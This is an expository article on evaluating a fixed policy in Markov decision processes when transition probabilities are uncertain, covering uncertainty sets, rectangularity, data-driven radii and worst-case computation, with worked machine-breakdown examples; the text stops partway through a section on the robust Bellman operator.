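# Evaluating a Fixed Policy When the Transition Model Is Uncertain: Robust Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes

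## The value of a policy under one model and under many

A Markov decision process models a system that a decision-maker controls step by step and that changes partly at random. At each step the system is in one of finitely many states. The decision-maker takes an action and receives a reward, and the system moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Operations researchers developed the model in the late 1940s and 1950s for problems such as managing inventory. It is now also the theoretical basis of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards.

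A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and evaluating it means calculating how much reward it collects in the long run. The standard calculation requires the exact transition probabilities, but in practice these are usually estimated from limited data. Robust policy evaluation instead finds the least reward the policy can collect over all the transition probabilities that remain plausible.

### One model

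The transition model, or kernel, gives the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The reward for taking $a$ in $s$ is $r(s,a)$, and higher rewards are better. (Some papers use costs instead, which only flips the signs.) A reward received $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. The discount factor can also be read as the probability that the process continues after each step, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the process lasts ten steps on average.

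A stationary policy $\pi$ assigns each state a probability for each action, $\pi(a \mid s)$, and the assignment never changes with time or with what happened earlier. Once $\pi$ is settled there is nothing left to decide, and the actions average out:

$$P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a), \qquad r_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,r(s,a).$$

What remains is a system that wanders among its states by the matrix $P_\pi$ and pays $r_\pi$ along the way. The subscripts can go when the policy is clear. The value $v(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from a start in $s$. Splitting off the first step gives

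$$v = r + \gamma P v,$$

which says that a state is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted average worth of wherever the system goes next. With $n$ states this is $n$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns. They always have exactly one solution,

$$v = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r = r + \gamma P r + \gamma^2 P^2 r + \cdots,$$

because each row of $P$ sums to 1, so the powers of $\gamma P$ die out like $\gamma^t$ and the series converges.

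Another way to compute the same answer is to guess a vector $u$ and repeatedly replace it with $r + \gamma P u$. Each replacement multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. If $u$ starts at $0$, the vector after $t$ rounds is the expected discounted reward over the first $t$ steps. The new entry for state $s$ uses only row $s$ of $P$, which holds the transition probabilities out of $s$. This dependence on a single row becomes important when $P$ is uncertain.

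The inverse matrix also has a meaning of its own. Let the start state be random, with distribution $\mu$. The occupancy measure $d(s) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s$, and $d^\top = \mu^\top (I - \gamma P)^{-1}$. It satisfies a flow equation, in which the visits to a state are the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from everywhere else:

$$d(s') = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_s d(s)\,P(s,s').$$

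The policy's expected return is then $\mu^\top v = \sum_s d(s)\,r(s)$, the sum over states of visits times reward. It is linear in the rewards but not in $P$, because $P$ appears in the equation that determines $d$.

### A machine that breaks

A machine has two states. In state G it works and earns a reward of 1 per step, and in state B it is broken and earns 0. At each step, a working machine breaks with probability $p$ and a broken one returns to service with probability $q$. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. The probabilities $p$ and $q$ already account for the operator's policy, so the only task left is to evaluate it.

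Both probabilities depend on how heavily the operator uses the machine, a number $\xi$ between 0 and 1:

$$p = 0.1 + 0.2\,\xi, \qquad q = 0.2 + 0.4\,\xi.$$

Heavy use wears the machine out faster, hence the rising $p$. The repair crew also gives heavily used machines faster service, hence the rising $q$. Suppose the best single estimate is $\xi = 0.5$, so $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.4$. This best estimate of the transition model is the nominal model. The equations are

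$$v(G) = 1 + 0.9\,\big(0.8\,v(G) + 0.2\,v(B)\big), \qquad v(B) = 0.9\,\big(0.4\,v(G) + 0.6\,v(B)\big).$$

The second equation gives $v(B) = \tfrac{0.36}{0.46}\,v(G)$. Substituting this into the first gives $v(G) = 7.19$ and $v(B) = 5.63$. Iteration from $(0,0)$ gives $(1,0)$, $(1.72, 0.36)$ and $(2.30, 0.81)$ in the first three rounds. After 63 rounds the error is certain to be below 0.01.

The occupancy measure from a start in G is 7.19 visits to G and 2.81 to B, ten in all. The first number equals $v(G)$, as it must when the only reward is 1 per visit to G. For general $p$ and $q$,

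$$v(G) = \frac{10\,(0.1 + 0.9\,q)}{0.1 + 0.9\,p + 0.9\,q}.$$

### Many models

Suppose the estimate is slightly off. If the true $p$ is 0.25 and $q$ is still 0.4, the machine is worth 6.72 from G instead of the nominal 7.19. We can't tell from the nominal value alone how much lower the true value might be.

The robust approach replaces the one model by an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, the collection of all transition models considered possible. The robust value of a policy is its lowest expected return over the set:

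$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mu^\top v_P, \qquad v_P = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi.$$

For the machine, $\mathcal{U}$ could contain one model for every $\xi$ from 0 to 1. The minimum is usually pictured as a game in which an adversary, often called Nature, sees the policy and then picks a model that gives it the lowest return, called a worst-case model. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that if $\mathcal{U}$ is closed, at least one worst-case model exists, because the return changes continuously with $P$. There may be several.

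Only the transition probabilities are uncertain here. Uncertain rewards are an easier problem because the return is linear in them. But if the reward depends on the next state, the expected reward $r_\pi$ also changes with $P$, so it is uncertain too. In a standard process, one can rewrite such rewards to depend only on $s$ and $a$, but Grand-Clément warns that this is not always valid when the model is uncertain.

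The idea goes back to *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973), which set up the max-min game and adapted a standard algorithm for finding good policies to it. The field grew quickly in the mid-2000s, when *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, technical report 2002, journal article 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) showed that, for well-chosen sets of transition models, the robust calculation takes almost the same amount of computation as the ordinary one. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) then built the set as a confidence region from an observed history, so that, with a chosen probability, the policy they compute does at least as well as its worst-case value.

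### Which probabilities can move independently

The property of an uncertainty set that matters most for computation is whether the adversary's choice in one place restricts its choice elsewhere. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, define the independent cases, where it does not, as Cartesian products, which contain every combination of choices from their separate parts.

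- *(s,a)-rectangular:* $\mathcal{U} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{U}_{s,a}$, one separate set of next-state distributions per state-action pair. Example: $p$ may be anything from 0.1 to 0.3 and $q$ anything from 0.2 to 0.6, whatever the other one is.
- *s-rectangular:* $\mathcal{U} = \prod_s \mathcal{U}_s$, one separate set per state, which may tie together the actions within that state. Example: a working machine can run slow or fast, and the unknown wear of one bearing sets the breakdown probability at both speeds but has no effect on repairs.
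- *Coupled*, or non-rectangular: the set links the probabilities of different states. Example: the single number $\xi$ sets both the breakdown probability in G and the repair probability in B.

Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. In the two-state machine the operator has no choice of action, so the two notions coincide there.

Grand-Clément tests for s-rectangularity by taking any two models in the set, using the first for the moves out of some states and the second for the moves out of the rest, and checking whether the combined model is still in the set. The machine's set of models fails this test. The breakdown probability is $p = 0.3$ at $\xi = 1$ and the repair probability is $q = 0.2$ at $\xi = 0$, but no $\xi$ gives both.

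In the $(p,q)$ plane, the possible pairs form a line segment from $(0.1, 0.2)$ to $(0.3, 0.6)$, which is the diagonal of a rectangle. Letting $p$ and $q$ vary separately would give the whole rectangle, which is the rectangular hull, the smallest s-rectangular set containing the segment.

Rectangularity is even quicker to check on a diagram of the process. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, illustrates this with three versions of a small example. The process is still s-rectangular when a variable appears on two transitions out of the same state, but it is no longer rectangular when the variable appears on transitions out of two different states. Pérez also notes that links between probabilities leave the adversary fewer options, which makes the worst case less pessimistic but harder to compute.

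In the definition of the robust value, the adversary chooses one model and keeps it for all time. Iyengar compares this static adversary with a dynamic one, which may choose again each time the system returns to a state-action pair. For a stationary policy and an (s,a)-rectangular set, both adversaries produce the same worst-case value. The dynamic adversary faces the same state, policy and prospects on every return, so a choice that was worst the first time remains worst.

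For a coupled set, the choice between a static and a dynamic adversary matters. A dynamic adversary could set $\xi = 1$ whenever the machine works and $\xi = 0$ whenever it is broken, which would remove the link between breakdowns and repairs. If the machine's probabilities are fixed but poorly measured, the static adversary is the right one.

### Why should a set be harder than a point?

Evaluating a policy under one model requires solving one linear system, whereas an uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many models. The number of models alone does not explain the difficulty of robust evaluation. Finding the best policy under one known model also involves infinitely many candidates, since a stationary policy can mix actions in any proportions, yet a linear program can find it in polynomial time.

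The shape of the function is a more likely cause of the difficulty. In the machine example, $v(G)$ is convex in $p$ for fixed $q$ and concave in $q$ for fixed $p$, so it is neither convex nor concave in the two jointly. A solver that stops at a local minimum is therefore not guaranteed, in general, to have found the lowest value. Grand-Clément works through a five-state example in which the system passes through two uncertain transitions in a row, and the value contains the product of their probabilities. Longer chains produce longer products.

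This explanation doesn't hold up either. The policy and the transition model enter the value in almost the same way, since $P_\pi$ is linear in each when the other is fixed, and the return is generally nonconvex in both. Yet maximising over policies is easy, while minimising over an arbitrary set of models is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method works in every case.

Grand-Clément points out that the asymmetry must come from the sets the decision-maker and the adversary choose from. A decision-maker can combine any choice of action in one state with any choice in another, so the set of stationary policies is a product over states. An s-rectangular uncertainty set gives the adversary the same freedom, and evaluation is then tractable for the usual sets. A coupled set restricts the adversary's combinations, as in the machine example, where the set excludes frequent breakdowns combined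 with slow repairs.

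## Choosing the uncertainty set

If the uncertainty set leaves out the true model, the robust value can exceed the policy's true value. If the set includes too many implausible models, the robust value becomes too low to be useful for decisions. Data determine part of the choice, but the set's shape and how it links transition probabilities across states also depend on the evaluator's assumptions.

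### Shapes around the observed frequencies

Suppose the data contain 60 transitions from a single state-action pair, with 30 to one next state, 18 to a second and 12 to a third. The observed frequencies $\bar p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ are the nominal model for this pair. The uncertainty set contains every probability distribution $p$ close enough to $\bar p$, and the usual sets differ in their measure of closeness.

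| Set | Condition on $p$ | What the evaluator accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $\ell_i \le p_i \le u_i$ for each next state $i$ | Several probabilities may sit at their limits at once, as long as the total is 1 |
| L1 ball | $\sum_i \lvert p_i - \bar p_i\rvert \le \psi$ | The whole error may fall on one pair of next states |
| L2 ball | $\sum_i (p_i - \bar p_i)^2 \le \beta^2$ | One large error uses up more of the radius than several small ones |
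| L∞ ball | $\max_i \lvert p_i - \bar p_i\rvert \le \beta$ | Common and rare next states have the same margin |
| KL ball | $\sum_i \bar p_i \log(\bar p_i / p_i) \le \beta$ | No next state that occurred in the data can have probability 0 |
| Chi-square ball | $\sum_i (p_i - \bar p_i)^2/\bar p_i \le \beta$ | Next states missing from the data are impossible |

The L1 radius is twice the amount of probability that the adversary can move between next states, so a radius of 0.4 lets it move 0.2. It may take all of that from the most valuable next state, whereas an L∞ ball limits the loss of each next state separately. This probably explains a finding cited in the review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) that L∞ sets are likely to work better than L1 sets when the value function is sparse, meaning that only a few states have nonzero value. With only three next states, an L1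 ball is the same set as an L∞ ball of half the radius, because the errors sum to zero and the largest must balance the other two.

An L2 ball can extend outside the set of probability distributions. In the example, the third probability reaches zero at an L2 distance of 0.245, and a larger ball contains vectors with negative entries unless the evaluator excludes them. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, assume a radius small enough to avoid this problem, but that assumption often fails when there is little data.

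The radius of the KL (Kullback–Leibler) ball can be set from the likelihood of the data. With $N$ observed transitions, the log-likelihood drops by $N \sum_i \bar p_i \log(\bar p_i/p_i)$ when $p$ replaces the best fit $\bar p$. In large samples, twice this drop approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, here with two degrees of freedom and a 95% point of 5.99. The radius is therefore $5.99/(2N) = 5.99/120 = 0.05$. The chi-square ball approximates the same region with twice the radius, 0.1, and allows the three probabilities to move by up to about 0.16, 0.14 and 0.13. These margins are narrower than the L1 margins derived below, but they hold only approximately, for large $N$.

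Some papers swap the roles of $p$ and $\bar p$ in the KL formula, and the swapped version rules out next states missing from the data, as the chi-square ball does. That is a strong assumption after 60 transitions, because a next state with probability 0.05 fails to appear in 60 draws about one time in twenty.

### A radius from the data

The most common finite-sample radius is for the L1 ball. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give a short proof of the bound behind it, a slightly simpler version of an inequality that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. Let $k$ be the number of possible next states, and let the $N$ transitions be independent draws from the true distribution $p^*$. The entries of $\bar p - p^*$ sum to zero, so the overestimates and the underestimates have the same total, and

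$$\|\bar p - p^*\|_1 = 2 \max_Q \big(\bar p(Q) - p^*(Q)\big),$$

where $Q$ ranges over sets of next states and $p(Q)$ is the probability of landing in $Q$. For one fixed $Q$, $\bar p(Q)$ is simply the share of the draws that landed in it. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded independent draws can stray from its mean, says that $\bar p(Q) - p^*(Q)$ reaches $\psi/2$ with probability at most $e^{-N\psi^2/2}$. There are $2^k - 2$ sets to consider, since the empty set and the full set always give a difference of zero. Adding up their probabilities gives

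$$\Pr\big(\|\bar p - p^*\|_1 \ge \psi\big) \le (2^k - 2)\,e^{-N\psi^2/2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ and solving for $\psi$ gives the radius

$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2^k-2}{\delta}}.$$

For the 60 transitions, with $k = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the radius is $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{30}\log 120} \approx 0.40$. So with 95% confidence, each true probability lies within 0.2 of the observed one, which gives the ranges 0.3 to 0.7, 0.1 to 0.5 and 0 to 0.4. Halving the radius takes four times as much data.

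That confidence applies to one state-action pair. If the process has 1,000 pairs and each has its own 95% ball, up to 50 balls on average could miss the true distribution. The usual remedy is to give each of the $M$ pairs an error probability of $\delta/M$, which puts a factor $M$ inside the logarithm. With 1,000 pairs, the radius in the example grows from 0.40 to 0.62. An evaluator who fixed a deterministic policy before seeing the data can divide by the number of states instead, because the policy uses only one pair in each state.

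The radius grows faster with the number of next states than with the number of pairs. If 100 next states were possible instead of three, the radius for 60 transitions per pair and 1,000 pairs would be 1.62, when the maximum distance between two distributions is 2. To keep the radius constant, the data per pair must grow in proportion to the number of states. The number of pairs also grows with the number of states, so the whole dataset must grow roughly with the square of that number.

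Extra knowledge can bring the radius back down. If the evaluator knows in advance how the states rank by value, as in an inventory problem where more stock is never worse, Petrik and Russell show that about $k$ sets $Q$ suffice instead of $2^k$, which reduces the radius from 1.62 to 0.70. Their Bayesian alternative starts from a prior over transition probabilities, draws samples from the posterior, centres the ball on their mean and picks the smallest radius that covers the required share of them. Its error probability has a different meaning because the method treats the data as fixed and the true model as random.

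Interval sets are built in much the same way. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) treats each transition count as a binomial draw, computes a confidence interval for each transition probability, and divides $\delta$ among all the transitions in the model. A state-action pair with no data gets the interval from 0 to 1 for every next state.

### The guarantee

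Suppose the evaluator builds $\mathcal{U}$ from data so that it contains the true model $P^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Then, with at least that probability,

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \mu^\top v_P \;\le\; \mu^\top v_{P^*}$$

for every policy at once. The proof takes one line: whenever $P^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{U}$, it is one of the models over which the left side takes its minimum.

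This argument holds for sets of any shape, including coupled sets. It also holds for all policies at once, so the evaluator may choose the policy after looking at the data, provided the set covers every state-action pair that policy could use. The bound remains valid if $\mathcal{U}$ is replaced by a larger set, but it is not guaranteed if the algorithm stops at a local minimum over $\mathcal{U}$, because the value it returns may exceed the true minimum.

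The condition is sufficient but stronger than necessary, at least for rectangular sets. For these sets, the robust value satisfies $\hat v(s) = r(s) + \gamma w(s)$, where $w(s)$ is the lowest expected next-state value the adversary can force in $s$, as derived in the next section. If, for every $s$, $w(s)$ is no higher than the true expectation of $\hat v$ at the next state, then $\hat v \le r + \gamma P^* \hat v$. Subtracting $v = r + \gamma P^* v$ gives $\hat v - v \le \gamma P^*(\hat v - v)$. Applying this inequality repeatedly shrinks the right side to zero, so $\hat v \le v$. The set therefore only has to be pessimistic enough for one value function, $\hat v$, and need not contain the true model.

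Petrik and Russell measured how conservative the bounds are in a small simulation, where one state leads to five others with values from 1 to 5. They generated 200 datasets of each size and aimed for a bound that failed 5% of the time. Bounds from confidence regions, both the L1 balls above and the Bayesian ones, never failed. A method that fitted the set to the value function gave tighter bounds that failed 5% of the time, as intended. On two complete decision processes, even that method's bounds never failed, which suggests that a robust value from a 95% region is often much more conservative than 95% confidence requires.

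### Where coupled sets come from

So far each state-action pair has had its own set, which makes the whole set (s,a)-rectangular. But states can be linked, most obviously through a shared physical quantity, like the usage level $\xi$ that drives both breakdowns and repairs in the machine example. Schnitzer and colleagues describe a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position the chance of successful communication is $c_1\theta_1 + c_2\theta_2$, where the engineers know the coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ for that position but not the channel reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. These two reliabilities determine the probabilities at thousands of positions. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) gives a medical example, in which genetic background and other patient characteristics affect many transitions between health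 states.

A total error budget also creates links, even between states that have nothing to do with each other physically. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, start from a rectangular set and add the rule that at most $D$ states may deviate from their nominal probabilities. With $D = 0$ only the nominal model remains, and with $D$ equal to the number of states the rule has no effect. They justify the budget by supposing that each state $s$ deviates independently with probability $\alpha_s$. With $a = \sum_s \alpha_s$ and $L = \log(1/\delta)$, the number of deviating states is then at most

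$$a + \tfrac{1}{3} L\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + 18a/L}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. If 100 states each deviate with probability 0.05, the formula gives 11.6, so a budget of 11 is enough at 95% confidence. A rectangular set would prepare for all 100.

The argument fits occasional faults better than estimation error. Frequencies from a finite sample are almost never exactly right, so the estimates for nearly every state are slightly off, and a budget on the size of the errors makes more sense than a budget on their number. Kumar and colleagues use such a budget, in the form of a single L_p ball around the entire transition table.

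Mannor and colleagues also study an adaptive version of their budget, which limits the number of time steps in which a dynamic adversary can cause a deviation. Suppose the system moves at random to one of two states and the budget is 1. The dynamic adversary can cause a deviation in whichever state comes up, while a static one must choose a state in advance. The adaptive version is easier to compute, and it suits temporary events such as storms and market crashes.

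Statistics supplies coupled sets as well. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, review the construction that Wiesemann and colleagues used for their confidence regions. It keeps every transition table whose log-likelihood is close enough to the maximum, and then replaces the log-likelihood by its second-order approximation. If all transitions are possible, the result is

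$$\sum_{s,a} N_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \frac{\big(P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\big)^2}{\bar P(s' \mid s,a)} \le c,$$

where $N_{s,a}$ counts the transitions from each pair and $c$ is a chi-squared quantile with one degree of freedom per free probability in the table. This is the chi-square ball again, with a single limit for all pairs together. It is an ellipsoid, and Li and colleagues argue that no confidence set is smaller when data are plentiful. The errors in different rows are statistically independent here, and the set is coupled all the same, because a large error in one row leaves less room for errors in the others.

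### What forcing independence costs

The simplest way to deal with a coupled set is to replace it with its rectangular hull. Kumar and colleagues use a geometric argument to show how much this adds. Think of a ball inside the smallest cube that contains it, with one dimension for each independent row. In $m$ dimensions the ball fills a share

$$\frac{\pi^{m/2}}{2^m\,\Gamma(m/2+1)}$$

of the cube. That is 79% in two dimensions, 52% in three and 0.25% in ten. Nearly all of the cube lies in its corners, where every row is badly wrong at the same time, and a ten-dimensional corner is more than three times as far from the nominal model as the surface of the ball.

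Comparing volumes overstates the harm, though. An evaluator who wants independent rows can build a rectangular set directly from the data instead of taking the hull of an ellipsoid. Suppose there are ten parameters, with each error measured in units of its standard error. The joint 95% region is a ball of radius 4.28. Ten separate 99.5% intervals also cover the truth jointly with at least 95% confidence, and they extend only 2.81 in each direction. The ball has 17% of the volume of the cube these intervals form.

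The loss in value also depends on which errors matter to the policy. Suppose the errors are small enough that their effects on the return add up. If all ten matter equally, the worst-case loss is 28.1 units over the cube and 13.5 over the ball. If only one matters, the loss is 2.81 over the cube and 4.28 over the ball. Independent intervals can thus give a tighter bound than the ball when the return depends on a few transitions, but they give a looser one when it depends on many.

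Li and colleagues report that, on a ten-state machine replacement problem, policies computed with the s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular hulls had costs up to 30% and 60% higher, respectively, under the true model than a policy computed with the ellipsoid. These losses come from choosing a policy, so they only indirectly measure how much the hulls harm the evaluation of a fixed policy.

For the rover, Schnitzer and colleagues used 100,000 simulated trajectories to compute bounds on the success probability of the policy that is optimal in the true model. In the smallest version, with about 192,000 states, estimating a separate interval for each transition gave a range from 0 to 0.797. When they kept only the channel reliabilities compatible with all the intervals and used these to recompute the interval for every transition, the range shrank to between 0.488 and 0.515. The recomputed set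 is still (s,a)-rectangular, so most of the looseness came from failing to pool the data, and the evaluator could remove it without giving up independence across state-action pairs in the calculation.

### Testing a set for rectangularity

The previous section's test of mixing two allowed models works because a set that always passes must be a product, meaning that it contains every combination of allowed rows. A row is all the next-state distributions out of one state. To see why the set must be a product, choose for each state a row that occurs in some allowed model. Start with the model that supplies the first row, swap in the second row from its own model, then the third, and so on. Each swap is one application of the test, so the final combination is allowed. The test for (s,a)-rectangularity works the same way with the distributions of single state-action pairs.

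A single mixture of allowed models that falls outside the set proves that the set is coupled. Suppose the whole table has a total L1 budget of 0.4. One allowed model has an error of 0.3 in state 1 and none elsewhere, and another has the same error in state 2. Taking state 1 from the first model and state 2 from the second gives a total error of 0.6, which exceeds the budget. The lightning budget with $D = 1$ is also coupled, because such a mixture can contain two deviating states. With separate balls, every such mixture stays in the set.

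Looking for a constraint or parameter that links two states is more reliable than testing a few mixtures, which can all succeed even when such a link exists. Mixing models that push that constraint to its limit in different states will usually confirm the link.

### A radius that is too small or too large

Simulation is the most direct check on the radius. The evaluator treats the nominal model as true, generates many datasets of the original size, rebuilds the set from each, and counts how often the robust value exceeds the return under the nominal model. A rate well above $\delta$ means that the radius is too small. A rate of zero, as in the experiments of Petrik and Russell, suggests that a smaller radius may be enough. If the average return after deployment stays below the robust value, the radius may be too small, or the process may drift over time or depend on more than its current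 state. In the last two cases, a larger radius would lower the robust value without correcting the model.

When transitions share parameters, the evaluator may learn earlier that the model is wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that sometimes no parameter value satisfies the intervals from all transitions, which leaves the set empty. If the parametric model is right and the intervals have their stated confidence, this happens with probability at most $\delta$. An empty set is therefore evidence that the assumed links between transitions are wrong, and the evaluator can instead use the separate intervals, which always contain the observed frequencies.

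If the radius is too large, the robust value approaches a lower bound that can be calculated without data. An adversary that can choose any probabilities moves the system to the state with the lowest reward and keeps it there, so the robust value from $s$ is $r(s) + \gamma\, r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest reward in any state. In the machine example, this value is 1 from state G, compared with a nominal value of 7.19. The rover's lower bound of 0 is similarly uninformative, since any success probability is at least 0.

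Computing both the highest and lowest values over the set makes the problem easier to spot. For one betting game, Schnitzer and colleagues found that the value ranged from 17.5 to 263 with separate intervals and from 56.5 to 65.5 with the shared parameters. It also helps to check for intervals that include zero, because they let the adversary remove a transition. If the machine's repair probability could be zero, the machine could stay broken for ever in the worst case. An evaluator who knows that repairs happen can replace the zero with a small positive number, which excludes that case but still allows very slow repairs.

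## Evaluating a policy when each state's uncertainty is independent

An s-rectangular uncertainty set lets the adversary choose each state's transitions independently, so the evaluator can find the worst case one state at a time. The evaluator starts with a guess at the state values, uses it to find the worst transition row for each state, updates the guess and repeats. This is ordinary iterative evaluation, except that each update takes the lowest expected value over the allowed rows instead of the expected value under one known row.

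### The worst case in one state

Suppose the three next states of the state-action pair with observed frequencies (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) have values 10, 6 and 2. The expected next-state value under these frequencies is 7.2. The one-state problem is to find the lowest expected value over all distributions in the uncertainty set.

With the L1 ball of radius 0.4, the adversary can move 0.2 of probability. Moving it from the best next state to the worst lowers the expectation the most, by 8 per unit of probability. The worst distribution is therefore (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and the expectation falls to 5.6.

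For $k$ next states and radius $\psi$, the same reasoning gives a short algorithm:

1. Sort the next states by value.
2. Raise the probability of the lowest-valued next state by $\varepsilon = \min(\psi/2,\ 1-\bar p_{\text{low}})$, where $\bar p_{\text{low}}$ is its nominal probability.
3. Take $\varepsilon$ away from the other next states, starting at the highest value and emptying each one before moving on.

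With a radius of 1.2, for example, the adversary moves 0.6 of the probability to the worst next state, taking all 0.5 from the best and 0.1 from the middle one. This leaves (0, 0.2, 0.8) and an expectation of 2.8. Because of the sorting, the running time grows like $k \log k$, while an ordinary average takes time proportional to $k$.

Let $q(\xi)$ be the lowest expectation at radius $\xi$. In the example, it starts at 7.2 and falls by 4 per unit of radius until $\xi = 1$, where the best next state has no probability left. It then falls by 2 per unit until $\xi = 1.6$ and stays at 2 after that. The curve never gets steeper because the adversary makes the most damaging moves first.

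Step 2 can assign probability to a next state that the system could never reach from the current one, if the evaluator has left that state on the list. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2021), in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this in their experiments by allowing only next states with positive nominal probability. This rule is reasonable when the nominal model comes from engineering knowledge. When the model is estimated from 60 observed transitions, the rule could exclude real next states, so a list of the physically possible ones is safer.

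Ho and colleagues also solve the one-state problem for weighted L1 balls, in which an error in one next state can use more of the radius than the same error in another. Sorting by value is no longer enough. Their example has values (2.9, 0.9, 1.5, 0), frequencies (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2) and weights (1, 1, 2, 2). Moving probability from the first next state to the fourth lowers the expectation by 2.9 per unit and uses 3 units of radius. Moving it to the second lowers the expectation by only 2.0 but uses 2 units. The adversary does that first because it lowers the expectation more per unit of radius. At a larger radius, it moves the same probability on from the second next state to the fourth. Their algorithm follows these changes as the radius grows from zero and takes about $Ck \log(Ck)$ time when there are $C$ different weights.

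### KL balls and other sets

The worst distribution in a KL ball has no such step-by-step construction, but a dual formula reduces the problem to one unknown. Let $z_i$ be the value of next state $i$. Put a price $\lambda$ on the divergence and a price $\zeta$ on the total probability. The adversary can then choose each probability separately, and the best choice is $p_i = \lambda \bar p_i/(z_i - \zeta)$, which gives low-valued next states more than their observed share. Substituting this back and solving for $\lambda$ leaves

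$$\min_{p}\ \sum_i p_i z_i \;=\; \max_{\zeta \,\le\, \min_i z_i}\ \Big[\,\zeta + e^{-\beta}\prod_i (z_i-\zeta)^{\bar p_i}\Big].$$

The function in brackets is concave, so bisection on its slope finds the maximum. For the radius 0.05 derived from 60 transitions, the maximum is 6.16 at $\zeta = -4.55$, and the worst distribution is about (0.37, 0.30, 0.33). The adversary would give probability to a next state missing from the data only if that state's value were below $\zeta = -4.55$, since otherwise it could lower the expected value more by using the same divergence to shift probability among the observed next states.

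If the set swaps the roles of $p$ and $\bar p$, the formula becomes

$$\min_{p}\ \sum_i p_i z_i \;=\; \max_{\lambda > 0}\ \Big[-\lambda\beta - \lambda \log \sum_i \bar p_i\, e^{-z_i/\lambda}\Big],$$

which gives 6.19 for the same radius. Nilim and El Ghaoui already used bisection for KL sets in 2005.

| Set and radius | Method | Cost for $k$ next states | Lowest expectation in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
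| Intervals, 0.2 either side | Start at the lower limits, then fill the lowest-valued next states first | $k\log k$ | 5.60 |
| L1 ball, 0.4 | Sort and move | $k\log k$ | 5.60 |
| L2 ball, 0.2 | $\sum_i \bar p_i z_i - \beta\,\lVert z - \text{average of } z\rVert_2$, if no probability becomes negative | $k$, otherwise about $k\log k$ | 6.07 |
| Chi-square ball, 0.1 | $\sum_i \bar p_i z_i - \sqrt{\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_{\bar p}(z)}$, if no probability becomes negative | $k$, otherwise more | 6.21 |
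| KL ball, 0.05 | Bisection on $\zeta$ | $k$ per bisection step | 6.16 |
| Any polytope | Linear program | up to about $k^{4.5}$ | depends on the set |

The L1, chi-square and KL radii in the table all use the same 60 transitions and 95% confidence level. The L1 ball lowers the policy's value by 1.6, while the other two lower it by about 1. Most of that gap arises because the L1 radius comes from a bound that holds for every sample size.

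### One budget for several actions

An s-rectangular set may link the actions within a state. Suppose a state has two actions with the same frequencies and next-state values as above, the policy takes them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a single L1 budget of 0.4 covers both. Each unit of budget lowers the expectation of the action it is assigned to by 4, which lowers the state's average by 3.2 for the first action and 0.8 for the second. The adversary therefore puts the whole budget on the first action, and the worst-case average is $0.8 \times 5.6 + 0.2 \times 7.2 = 5.92$. Two separate budgets of 0.4 would give 5.6, and an even split of the shared budget would give 6.4.

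For larger budgets, the adversary multiplies the slope of each straight segment of each action's curve $q_a(\xi)$ by the action's probability, then allocates the budget to the segments with the largest weighted slopes first. If the policy's probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted slopes would be 2.4 and then 1.2 for the first action, and 1.6 and then 0.8 for the second. The first 1.0 of budget would go to the first action and the next 1.0 to the second, after which the adversary would return to the first.

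Ho and colleagues find the same allocation by putting a price on the budget. At a given price, the adversary buys budget for each action as long as the damage per unit exceeds the price. Raising or lowering the price by bisection makes the total purchase match the budget $\kappa$. The idea also works for curved sets. With the swapped KL divergence, for instance, the lowest average is

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\ \Big[-\lambda\kappa - \lambda\sum_a \log\sum_i \bar p_{a,i}\,e^{-\pi_a z_i/\lambda}\Big],$$

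where $\pi_a$ is the probability of action $a$. A deterministic policy needs none of this, because all the damage comes from the one action it takes and the whole budget goes there.

### The adversary's decision process

Let $w_s(v)$ be the answer to the one-state problem in state $s$ when the next states have values $v$. The robust Bellman operator $T$ replaces the value of every state by its reward plus the discounted answer:

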